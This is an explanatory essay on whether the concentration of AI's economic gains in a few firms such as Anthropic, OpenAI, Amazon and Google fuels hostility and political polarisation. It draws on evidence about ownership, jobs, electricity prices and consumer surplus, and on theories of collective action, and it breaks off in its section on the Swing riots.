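# Does the concentration of AI's gains in a few firms divide society and polarise politics?

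## The argument and its four premises

In current politics, "artificial intelligence" (AI) mostly means software like ChatGPT. These programs learn from large amounts of text and other data, and can then write, code, answer questions and do more and more office work. A few companies build the strongest ones. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google and Meta, already giants of search and social media, make their own. All of them depend on data centres, buildings full of computers that train or run AI models and use a lot of electricity. Many critics argue that AI enriches a handful of firms while workers, electricity customers and the neighbours of data centres bear the burden, and that this unfairness turns people against the firms and eventually against each other.

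Two United States senators who agree on little else have made versions of this argument. Of the two main American parties, the Democrats, on the left, generally want more regulation of business and higher taxes on the rich, while the Republicans, on the right, generally want less of both. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wants his party to side with workers against large companies. In *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, an essay in the conservative religious magazine First Things, he warned that a few companies were assembling "a concentration of capital, information, and political power without precedent" in American life. He described a K-shaped country, with a short upper arm of engineers, investors and founders who grow rich and a long lower arm of truck drivers, paralegals and new graduates who lose their work. Hawley (2026), in *Hawley Op-Ed*, urged the government to listen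 to people who feel that technology companies have left them to bear the costs.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, gives a diagnosis close to Hawley's. In *Warren for TIME* (2026), she wrote that the American economy already "funnels wealth to the ultra-rich" and that AI "threatens to supercharge this divide". She pointed to layoffs and to rising electricity bills near data centres. Warren would start with a tax on the energy that data centres use, and would spend the money on health care, education and a jobs guarantee. Hawley would instead keep some jobs for humans by law and stop companies from building more data centres until they agree to supply their own power. Despite these differences, the two senators jointly asked the federal energy statistics agency in March 2026 to make data centres report their electricity use every year (Office of Senator Warren, *Warren, Hawley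 Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

Neither senator speaks for a united party. The administration of President Donald Trump, a Republican, has backed the AI companies' expansion. In June 2026, Hawley told his fellow Republicans that they must choose between the donor class and the worker. American Compass, the conservative group that hosted the speech, recommended to its readers an article that called the speech an "implicit indictment" of Vice President J.D. Vance's position on AI. In a speech the same month, which her office released as *Warren Calls on Congress and Antitrust Enforcers to Take on Corporate Power* (2026), Warren blamed judges appointed by presidents of both parties for letting large companies merge.

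Outside Congress, *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), an essay in the Guardian, makes a broader case. Schneier and Sanders think the fights over data centres are legitimate but too small. They argue that AI companies want to capture the value that whole industries now create, starting with customer service and sales, then software, design, management and legal work. They estimated that American companies were spending three-quarters of a trillion dollars on data centres in 2026, which they consider small compared with the value the companies hope to capture. Poorer communities get what the essay calls "an inequitable bargain", in which developers profit from local land and power and bring few jobs. Schneier and Sanders conclude that the concentration of wealth and power in these companies is a greater danger to society than anything else about AI.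 They want taxes on AI computing, state regulation, limits on corporate money in politics, and publicly controlled AI systems as an alternative.

### The four premises

Put together, these statements amount to a chain:

1. The gains from AI go mainly to a few firms, while other people bear much of the cost.
2. People see this and think it unfair.
3. Their sense of unfairness becomes hostility to the firms.
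4. The hostility splits society, or the political parties, into opposed camps.

The senators and the essayists spend most of their effort on the start of the argument. Concentration of gains means that a large share of the money and power a technology produces goes to a few firms and their owners. The definition includes power because AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on elections. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), a commentary from a Washington research institute, reports that one pro-AI super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns) began with 140 million dollars. Ordinary users gain too. Someone who would pay 50 dollars a month for a chatbot but pays 20 gets a benefit worth 30, which economists call consumer surplus and which doesn't appear in company accounts. Whether the gains go "mainly" to the firms depends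 on how large that benefit is across all AI users. Schneier and Sanders also concede that demand for giant data centres may fall as smaller models run on people's own phones and computers, which would weaken one of the firms' advantages.

Even if the gains are as lopsided as the critics believe, the argument requires people to notice, and they may overestimate or underestimate the imbalance. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom they believe AI helps and harms, and how. It argues that these beliefs will decide whether politicians can use AI for partisan gain, whatever the real distribution turns out to be. People may also notice the imbalance without objecting to it, for example if they know that the founders of AI companies have become very rich but think the founders earned it.

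A sense of unfairness may not lead to producer hostility, which is dislike or distrust of the companies that make a technology, or action against them, as distinct from dislike of the technology itself. Someone can use ChatGPT daily and distrust OpenAI. Producer hostility becomes a backlash when it takes an organised or politically visible form, as in Festus, Missouri, where voters removed every council member up for re-election after the council approved a data centre. But people who feel a sense of unfairness might instead become resigned, or angry at the government that allowed the situation. Hostility can also have other causes. *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, by the economist Paul Krugman, lists five, with the link between AI and a wealthy few last, after fear of job losses, the feeling that companies force AI on people, the data centres themselves, and a distrust of technology firms that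 predates ChatGPT.

In one extreme case, in April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, reported that the 20-year-old had written about AI as a threat to human survival and had described AI executives as "almost nothing like you". His complaint about executives sounds like resentment of an elite, but his complaint about human survival would remain even if the companies gave all their profits away.

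The proponents offer the least support for the remaining premise, that society splits into camps. Hostility to AI firms seems so far to have united a Republican and a Democrat over the same letter. Schneier and Sanders themselves note, with some surprise, that opposition to data centres does not follow party lines. At a conservative conference in 2025, Hawley warned that AI would create a "caste system", with a few very powerful people above a hollowed-out working class (UnHerd, 2025). That would be a division between classes, and it could split both parties.

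### Kinds of division

The word "division" has several meanings here, which one example can separate. If two parties have 100 supporters each, and 70 in each party oppose the AI firms, then producer hostility nationwide is 70%.

The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters who hold a given view. Here it is 0. If opposition rises from 70 to 90 in one party and falls from 70 to 50 in the other, the country still contains 140 opponents out of 200 people. A national poll would record no change, but the partisan gap would grow to 40 points. If opposition instead rises to 90 in both parties, national opposition rises by 20 points and the gap stays at 0. The overall level of public anger therefore doesn't show whether the anger divides the parties.

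Issue polarisation is growing distance between the positions that opposed political camps take on a question. The move from 70 and 70 to 90 and 50 is an example, but it could happen without anyone changing their mind about the firms. Twenty opponents of the firms could leave the second party for the first while twenty non-opponents went the other way. The parties would stay the same size, and the gap would still be 40 points. Political scientists call this sorting. In *Affect, Not Ideology*, Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes describe one camp in the American debate, which holds that most of the public remains in the centre and that sorting accounts for what little movement there has been. Complete separation into two blocs is rare. *Do Polarization Narratives Apply to Politics on the Periphery?*, a study of Atlantic Canada, notes that only a minority of people hold views consistently at one end of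 the spectrum across many issues.

Affective polarisation is growing dislike between supporters of opposed parties, whatever they think about particular issues. Iyengar and colleagues proposed this definition of polarisation, borrowing the older idea of social distance, meaning how close a relationship people will accept with members of another group. In the starting case, each party has 70 opponents. If each side then comes to believe that the other side's politicians have taken the AI firms' money, supporters of the two parties still agree about the firms but like each other less. The partisan gap stays at 0 while affective polarisation rises. This scenario is plausible because rival AI companies are paying for campaigns.

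Social division is a lasting difference in interests or attitudes between social groups such as classes, generations or regions. The same numbers can produce it too. If half of each party's supporters have university degrees, and 50% of the graduates and 90% of the non-graduates oppose the AI firms, then each party still has 70% opposed and the partisan gap is still 0, but there is a 40-point gap between graduates and non-graduates. This is roughly Hawley's K. Political scientists who study such divisions have in mind conflicts that last for generations, so one bad year in the polls for AI companies would not qualify. *The evolving study of political polarization*, a review of the field, traces the idea to work on the old European conflicts between workers and owners, town and country, and Church and state, around which party systems formed.

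### The rival view

Many people accept that Americans are angry at AI companies but think AI has only brought older divisions to the surface. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, a post on the blog Precariat Musings, dates the trouble to around 1980. It argues that elites in the English-speaking countries have since kept most of the gains from economic change and pushed the risks onto everyone else, so people judge AI by their memories of closed factories, stagnant wages and expensive housing. The post quotes the technology journalist Brian Merchant, who thinks that "AI populism" is really just populism. Sun, who defines AI populism as the view that AI is an elite project to be resisted, partly agrees. She expects most people who protest against AI or regulate it to care mainly about how it affects beliefs and agendas they already had.

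A misplaced quotation in the Brookings commentary gives this view some support. The commentary sets Hawley's warning about AI beside one from Warren, that big technology companies have "too much power over our economy, our society, and our democracy". Warren (2019) wrote those words in *Here's How We Can Break Up Big Tech*, more than three years before ChatGPT existed, about Amazon, Facebook and Google. Her complaint about online shopping and search applies unchanged to the AI companies. One senator's consistency proves little about voters, but it suggests that the grievance existed before AI became its target.

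Widespread hostility to AI firms would fit both views, so a poll that finds it cannot decide between them. The views differ on who would be hostile, when, and what would change it. If the concentration of gains is to blame, hostility should grow as the firms' gains and other people's costs grow, and it should be strongest among those who lose, or think they lose, whichever party they support. Sharing the gains should reduce it. If AI is only a new occasion for existing divisions, the best predictor of people's views of AI firms should be what they already thought of corporations, government and the other party. The camps should resemble those in earlier disputes. Opinion should also shift when party leaders take sides, because supporters use signals from their leaders, known as party cues, to decide what they think about an unfamiliar issue.

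Some early evidence fits the second set of expectations but settles little. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites work by Schepman and Rodway that links negative attitudes to AI with distrust of corporations. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that beliefs about AI's winners and losers already divide voters along existing partisan lines. But people may distrust corporations because they have watched earlier gains go to a few. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, suggests this in *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (The Atlantic, 2026), where he says that many Americans doubt they will be among AI's winners and base that doubt on the last 20 years of technology.

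Comparisons between countries have the same problem. The blogger at Precariat Musings points out that people in China are much more cheerful about AI than Americans, and credits their trust in a government that has raised living standards since 1979. That seems to support the view that trust in institutions matters more than AI. But people in China also shared in the gains, and the blogger's own remedy is to share them. If a stricter version of the rival view is right, and party loyalty matters most, that remedy would be nearly useless.

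Timing may distinguish the two views better. If the concentration of gains caused the jump from 0 to 40 points in the imaginary two-party country, we would expect the jump only after one party's supporters began to lose more from AI than the other's, or to believe they did. If party loyalty caused it, the jump would come soon after the leaders took opposite sides, even if nobody's job or electricity bill had changed.

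## Who gains from AI and who pays

Critics begin with the financial claim that the gains from AI go mainly to a few firms while others bear the cost. Much of this can be checked. If it is true, it should show in four places: the accounts of the firms and their shareholders, the benefits that users get, the job market, and the bills and budgets of places that host data centres. These can't be added into a single total, because the value of a founder's shares changes with the market, users' benefits are measured only through surveys, and company accounts don't record the graduates nobody hired.

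### Firms and their owners

AI companies usually describe their sales as annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew from 30 billion dollars at the start of 2026 to 105 billion in August, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*. Anthropic accounted for most of the growth, with its revenue rising from 9 billion to a reported 65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

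Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion in all, the largest such sale on record. The shares closed that day at $97.17, and *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion. A day later, with the price down to about $85, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put it at only $1.1 trillion. The price fell by an eighth, so most of the difference must come from how many shares each article counted. About 13 billion shares already exist. The higher value requires about 18 billion, which presumably includes shares the company still owes to employees and to lenders who can convert their loans to stock. By December 4 the price was 45% above the offer price, which values the company at about $1.6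 trillion with 13 billion shares and $2.2 trillion with 18 billion.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders held about 20 billion dollars' worth of shares after the company's IPO. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reported that Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. The two had invested about 51 billion dollars in total, and their stakes were worth some 308 billion at the offer price. Two companies and seven people therefore own about 40% of the existing shares. The founders have pledged 80% of their holdings to philanthropy, but the pledge is not legally binding.

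Control is more concentrated than ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general votes and belongs to a company set up by the seven founders. Amazon and Google have no votes on their shares. A trust of outsiders with no financial stake elects most of the directors, which is an unusual check on founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

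Ordinary savers also own some of these companies through pension and index funds, and anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic shares. But this spreads the gains less widely than it might seem, because the richest tenth of American households owned close to nine-tenths of all household-owned shares in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve.

### Why so few companies compete

A company that wants to build a leading model has to pay for most of the computing before the model earns anything. Training costs the same whether a thousand people use the result or a billion, so the training cost per customer is lower for a company with more customers. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that Anthropic has signed deals committing it to spend 900 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the coming years. It must spend 70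 billion of that within twelve months, more than its annualised revenue in July. Even Google, one of the richest companies in the world, planned to raise 80 billion dollars for its own construction, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

Few newcomers can make promises of this size, and those that can usually get the money from companies that are already large. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to spend at least 121 billion dollars with Google by 2033 and at least 110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee on these sales. Amazon and Google also sell their own models, which compete with Claude, and Anthropic told investors that the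 resulting conflicts of interest are hard to foresee fully. Amazon and Google collect rent, fees and a share of the profits when Anthropic does well, and they still have their own customers if it does badly.

The ranking of the companies that make AI models changes fast. Anthropic had less than half of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the start of 2026 but had overtaken OpenAI by the end of July. Google's Neon model is taking customers from both, and Amazon has just released Ergo, an open model that users liked in its first days, according to Forlini. These companies can't charge whatever they like while a rival is a few weeks behind. From his reading of the filing, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and he notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the plan works for one company first, its lead could become very hard to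 close, though no company has kept such a lead so far.

### The firms' own costs, and everyone else's exposure to them

The owners of AI companies have also taken on large costs. OpenAI made an operating loss of 13.5 billion dollars in its latest reported quarter and expects to use up 45 billion in cash this year, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Ortutay reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division have each lost more money than they have made.

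Some headline losses are misleading, though. Anthropic reported a net loss of 80.7 billion dollars for the first half of 2026, on revenue of 16.3 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributed 72.4 billion of the loss to convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can swap for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required the company to record the lenders' gain as a loss. Its operating loss was 693 million dollars, and its operations brought in 3.9 billion in cash.

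Lawsuits have cost the firms less than computing has. Anthropic paid 1.5 billion dollars, about 3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had used pirated copies, and the settlement won final approval in July 2026. This is one of the few cases in which an AI company has directly paid people who said it had harmed them. The sum was less than 2% of what Anthropic raised in November. OpenAI's potential liability is more uncertain. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October over harm to users.

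If the investors who chose these risks lose their money, the losses would spread beyond them, so the rich would not be the only ones paying for AI. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the world's financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than 300 billion dollars of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026).

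Anthropic is an example of this circularity. If its customers stopped spending, it would struggle to pay Google and Amazon for computing, and their sales would fall. Their stakes in Anthropic would also lose value, reducing their reported profits. Amazon booked 62.9 billion dollars of gains on private investments in nine months, mostly from Anthropic. Nvidia and other chip makers, which also bought Anthropic shares in November, would lose both a customer and an investment. Pension funds and insurers hold shares and bonds in all these companies. Lenders that took losses would become more cautious with all borrowers, including builders and small businesses that have nothing to do with AI, and construction workers would lose jobs when data centre projects stopped.

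The damage from a crash in AI shares would depend mostly on debt. When technology shares crashed in 2000, the recession that followed was mild, while the fall in house prices after 2006 broke banks because so much lending depended on those prices. AI companies paid for their early expansion largely out of profits and investors' money, which is less dangerous than borrowing, but the Bank worries that they now borrow more. On December 4, the news about OpenAI and a scandal at Nvidia caused Nvidia's shares to fall 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, to fall 12%. So far, the worst harm to the public has been a one-day fall in the value of retirement accounts. Still, people who own no shares get none of the gains while the boom lasts and could lose their jobs if it ends.

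### Workers

The best evidence on jobs in the United States comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, a payroll processor, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They used existing ratings to sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared employment in the groups by age.

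The study found no wave of job losses across its whole sample. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10), compared with 15% lower a year earlier.

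About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that AI destroyed a fifth of young people's jobs. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%. Employers hired fewer young people but did not fire many more. The decline appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment held steady or rose where they use it to help with tasks. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and base pay hardly adjusted for anyone.

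Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say their findings are descriptive and don't establish what AI caused. The gap between more and less exposed occupations had already widened at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. It shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation needs, and it is larger in their sample, which overrepresents big firms, than in national surveys. But the gap remained when they left out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Those are good reasons to doubt that it reflects only the end of the 2021 hiring boom.

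A cruder calculation gives a much larger number. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that helps workers adapt to AI, compared white-collar employment with its growth path from 2005 to 2019 and found about 1.5 million jobs missing. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Here too the missing workers are mostly people employers never hired. But the 1.5 million figure depends on the 2005–2019 trend, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. The Rockefeller Foundation notes that leading AI developers take part in RAISE US, which gives the group a stake in the subject, though their influence would probably make the estimate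 smaller.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in Britain. In France, since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment has not fallen noticeably (Banque de France, *Generative AI*, 2026). The Canadian evidence fits least well with blaming AI. Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). In the United States, however, young people in less exposed jobs have done well, which suggests that a weak economy does not fully explain the fall in hiring there.

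The measurable harm to workers falls on a narrow group at the start of their careers. Another small group has done extremely well. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, and the share sale made thousands of them rich.

### Neighbours and electricity customers

A data centre brings a lot of building work but few permanent jobs. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 study by the state legislature's audit commission, estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs a year in the state, most of them connected with construction. A typical building might have 1,500 workers on site at the peak of construction and about 50 once it was running.

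Data centres can bring local governments a lot of tax revenue. In five Virginia localities with established data centres, the commission found that the industry supplied from under 1% to 31% of local revenue. A county at the top of that range can use the money to cut residents' property taxes or build schools. But the state gave up 928 million dollars in sales tax in the 2023 financial year through an exemption meant to attract the industry, so a county's gain is partly a transfer from taxpayers elsewhere in the state.

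In *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, Wiser and colleagues (2025) found that average electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall from 2019 to 2024 in the states where demand grew fastest. While the grid has spare capacity, the wires and poles cost much the same however much power they carry, so selling more power lowers the charge per unit.

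Where it doesn't, new demand raises the price for everyone. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added 9.3 billion dollars to the cost of the auction for 2025–26, which came to 14.7 billion instead of about 5.4 billion. Utilities pass that cost on to households and businesses. The period Wiser and colleagues studied ended before those charges began, so the two findings can both be true.

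The Virginia auditors judged that data centres were paying their fair share under the rates of the time, but that building power stations and lines for them would probably raise everyone's electricity costs. They estimated that by 2040 a typical household served by the state's largest utility would pay an extra 14 to 37 dollars a month, before inflation.

Critics rarely mention the geographical mismatch in these figures. The host county collects the property tax, while the electricity cost is spread over a region of more than 60 million people, most of whom live nowhere near a data centre. The neighbours bear the noise, the traffic and the loss of land but may gain financially overall, whereas a household two states away gets a higher bill and no tax revenue.

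### What users get

More than a billion people use AI, many of them for free, and the analysis so far has left out what they gain. The usual estimate comes from *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, a Wall Street Journal article by Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025). They offered people varying sums of money to give up access to generative AI for a month. On average, users wanted $98 to do so. With about 82 million adult users in the United States, that gives a consumer surplus of roughly $97 billion for 2024. The leading companies' US revenue from these products that year was about $7 billion.

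On those numbers, users got nearly fourteen times what the companies took in, and the companies were losing money. A single year's benefit isn't comparable with a company's value, though, because that value reflects all the profits investors expect in the future. A benefit of 97 billion dollars every year, discounted at 5%, is worth about 1.9 trillion dollars today. That is in the same range as Anthropic's value, and it covers only one country, in a period when far fewer people used AI.

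Users have also gained most from past innovations. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations in the second half of the twentieth century, because competitors copied them and prices fell. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put similar pressure on AI prices. A company that dislikes OpenAI's prices can run Ergo or one of the many Chinese models instead, and the threat of switching benefits even customers who stay. Businesses still need computers to run these models, and many will rent them from Amazon, which is why it can afford to give Ergo away.

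There is some reason to doubt the $97 billion estimate. It relies on the average amount people say they would accept to give up AI, and a few enthusiasts can raise an average a lot. Richer people ask for more money to give up the same thing, so measuring in dollars gives their enjoyment more weight. The method also doesn't subtract losses to people who don't use AI, such as an illustrator whose clients now make their own pictures. And investors are funding part of the surplus. OpenAI is spending far more than it earns while it builds an advertising business, and if it must eventually make a profit, users will probably get less for free or see more advertisements.

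### Which parts of the premise hold

AI does concentrate wealth and control, as Anthropic's ownership alone shows. The cost of computing also gives the largest cloud companies a share of the gains, whichever developer leads. Hawley's and Warren's warnings about power are better supported here than their warnings about money, because cheap chatbots give users no say in how the founders run a company.

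The claim that AI's gains go mainly to a few firms is harder to defend. The best estimate is that American users gained far more from AI in 2024 than the companies earned, though revenue and use have both grown enormously since then. AI companies could eventually keep a larger share of the value than earlier innovators did, particularly if one company gets far ahead of the others, but that hasn't happened yet.

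Higher electricity charges in the PJM region are real and fall on people who had no choice about them. The harm to young workers in exposed jobs is likely but not proven, and there is no evidence yet of mass unemployment. The financial danger is still only a risk. Some of the people who bear these costs also use AI. The same 23-year-old may get $1,000 worth of help a year from a chatbot and lose a first job worth $50,000, and would be worse off even if users as a whole gained.

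## When uneven gains turn people against a technology's makers

A graduate who loses a first job to a chatbot may blame the company that made it, the employer who bought it, the government, or nobody. The critics' second and third premises hold only if people like her think the outcome is unfair and blame the makers. Scholars have studied when this happened with older technologies, from threshing machines to genetically modified maize, but disagree about whether to expect a lot of resistance or very little.

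### People resist loss

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar who taught at Harvard, followed disputes over new products across nearly 600 years, including coffee, the printing press, margarine, farm machinery, recorded music and genetically modified salmon. In an interview with Samantha Spooner, *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, he said that people who oppose new things "resist loss", which can be of income, identity, worldview or power. He denied that they are reacting to novelty or acting out of ignorance. A dance-hall musician replaced by a record player loses income, a craftsman loses part of his identity when a machine copies his skill, and a ruler who can't control the printing presses loses power.

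Juma thought that people resist a technology harder when they believe its benefits will go to a small section of society while its risks reach a much wider one, or when the harm comes at once and the benefits come later. He therefore expected fiercer fights over technology in very unequal societies. He also found distrust of governments and companies behind many modern disputes. But in his account loss comes first and the concentration of gains intensifies resistance, whereas critics of AI usually put concentration first.

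Opposition to margarine shows how little the concentration of gains may matter. Margarine was a cheap substitute for butter that helped poor households but hurt dairy farmers, and American lawmakers passed taxes and restrictions meant to keep it off the market. Farmers could oppose it without believing that its makers were getting too rich. In *Change's Challengers*, a review of Juma's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Alex Trembath notes that the dairy lobby was fractured and unorganised until it had margarine to fight. He also quotes Juma's remark that challenges to new technologies are "often clothed in other concerns". If that is right, the reasons people give are a poor guide to their motives. Someone who calls a product unsafe may be worried about wages, and complaints about billionaires may also reflect other worries.

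Juma picked technologies that had caused a fight, so his cases can't show how often people accept a loss without resisting. His idea of loss is also so broad that a historian can find a loss behind any dispute in hindsight. To test his thesis, a researcher has to measure the loss separately from the resistance.

### Why most losers stay quiet

*The Logic of Collective Action*, a 1965 book by the economist Mancur Olson, gave a reason to expect very little resistance. It argued that people who share an interest often do nothing about it, because each of them benefits from the group's success whether or not they helped. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won a Nobel prize for her work on how communities manage shared resources, wrote that this argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

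People often have little reason to campaign for a gain they would share with many others. Suppose that *n* people would share a gain of *V* equally, and that one person's effort raises the chance of success by *p*. That person can expect to gain *p* × *V*/*n*, and will bother only if this is worth more to them than the effort. Data centres added $9.3 billion to the PJM power auction, which is at most about $155 for each person in the region. Each person would save that much if regulators made the data centres pay it. If a week of phone calls to officials raised the chance of that by one in ten thousand, the calls would be worth about a cent and a half to the caller. A company responsible for a tenth of the new demand would have $930 million at stake, so the same change in the odds would be worth $93,000 to it, which is enough to pay for some lobbying.

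Olson's encyclopedia entry *collective action* (2008) describes two ways a group can get its members to contribute. The group can be so small that each member's contribution makes a visible difference to the others. Or it can have "selective incentives", meaning rewards and penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Unions have made membership a condition of the job, and medical associations offer journals, certification and referrals. Consumers, taxpayers and the poor mostly have no such incentives. The unemployed don't either, because they can't make anyone join an organisation as a condition of employment and have no workplace where they would meet.

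The young workers who seem to bear most of the measurable harm from AI fit this description well. Employers never hired them, so they don't know each other, and most can't tell which job they would have got. Doctors and lawyers are much better placed because, as Olson points out, they were usually well organised before unions existed. On this logic, doctors and lawyers should win legal protection from AI long before call-centre workers do, even if they need it less.

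Concentration helps the firms defend themselves against their critics. The fewer firms there are, the more easily they can agree on a political strategy, and the more each one gains from it. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing has further concentrated capital, which gives the industry more reason to seek regulatory capture, meaning influence over its own regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a similar point about laws on large technology companies, since each voter has only a small stake in those laws. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a tax on AI might pass only in a weakened form, because the firms have money and expertise while the people the tax is meant to help are scattered.

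Early evidence from legislatures looks much as Olson would have expected. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches in 33 parliaments, found that talk about AI and work had risen since 2023 but still made up less than 1% of speeches in 2026. Politicians of most parties rarely mentioned compensating people who lose out, and the few who did were almost all on the left. But compensation may get little attention because few people have lost out so far.

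Olson's critics think he underestimated the ability of large groups to act together. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell pointed out that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute, and that in practice they often act more. A lawsuit that protects ten million people may cost no more than one that protects ten thousand, and the larger group is more likely to include a rich sympathiser or a determined retired lawyer with time to spare.

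Olson's theory is also about action, and people can be hostile without acting. Telling a pollster that you distrust OpenAI takes almost no effort, so producer hostility can be very common in a country with hardly any backlash. The backlash may then appear quickly if someone makes it easy to join, for example by putting a question about a data centre on a ballot that people are already filling in.

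### Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that Olson had described only one kind of politics. In the 1970s Wilson sorted government policies by whether their costs and benefits fell on a few people or on many, as explained by Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*. That gives four combinations, each with its own sort of conflict:

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
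|---|---|---|
| Benefits go to a few | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight and bargain, like unions and employers | Client politics: the beneficiaries quietly get their way, like an industry with a subsidy |
| Benefits go to many | Entrepreneurial politics: a campaigner or politician rouses the public against an industry, as happened with American car safety in the 1960s | Majoritarian politics: little organised conflict, as with state pensions |

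Olson's puzzle belongs to client politics. In entrepreneurial politics, a scattered public sometimes wins anyway, because an ambitious politician has a lot to gain from taking up its cause. According to Gustavsson, campaigns of this kind usually focus on an "evil", and work best if they can personify it in a corporation. They also tend to avoid compromise, which would spoil the moral appeal. Concentration may help the opposition, because a handful of famous firms with famous founders is much easier to campaign against than a trend in software.

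Wilson's table classifies policies, and most writers who apply it to AI still write about policies, such as a tax. A technology is harder to place because it distributes gains and losses in several ways at once. When a county approves a data centre, a developer gains and the neighbours lose, so both sides have a reason to organise. The higher electricity charges are spread across millions of people, so they belong to client politics. A law that made AI firms pay to retrain workers would fall under entrepreneurial politics.

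Gustavsson raised the further problem that the table needs a starting point for measuring gains and losses. If Sweden cut its top tax rate from 65% to 60%, the rich would seem to gain compared with last year, but to bear a burden compared with no income tax. A graduate who can't find a first job has lost nothing compared with last year, when she was a student, but a great deal compared with what she expected. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined*, which uses the table for teaching, says that it can't reliably predict outcomes.

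Even so, Olson and Wilson together suggest roughly where organised opposition is likely to form: where each person's loss is large and sudden, the losers already know each other, and they have few other ways to earn a living. Taxi drivers, who meet at ranks and hold licences they have paid for, are a modern example. Where each loss is small, people are likely to grumble without organising until an entrepreneur or an easy way to join in comes along.

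### The Swing riots

A study of farm workers in 1830s England tests much of this, measuring the technology separately from the unrest. Threshing, which separates grain from chaff, was slow work with a hand-held flail, and it had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials across 45 counties. People called these the Captain Swing riots, after the signature on threatening letters to farmers. The army put them down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

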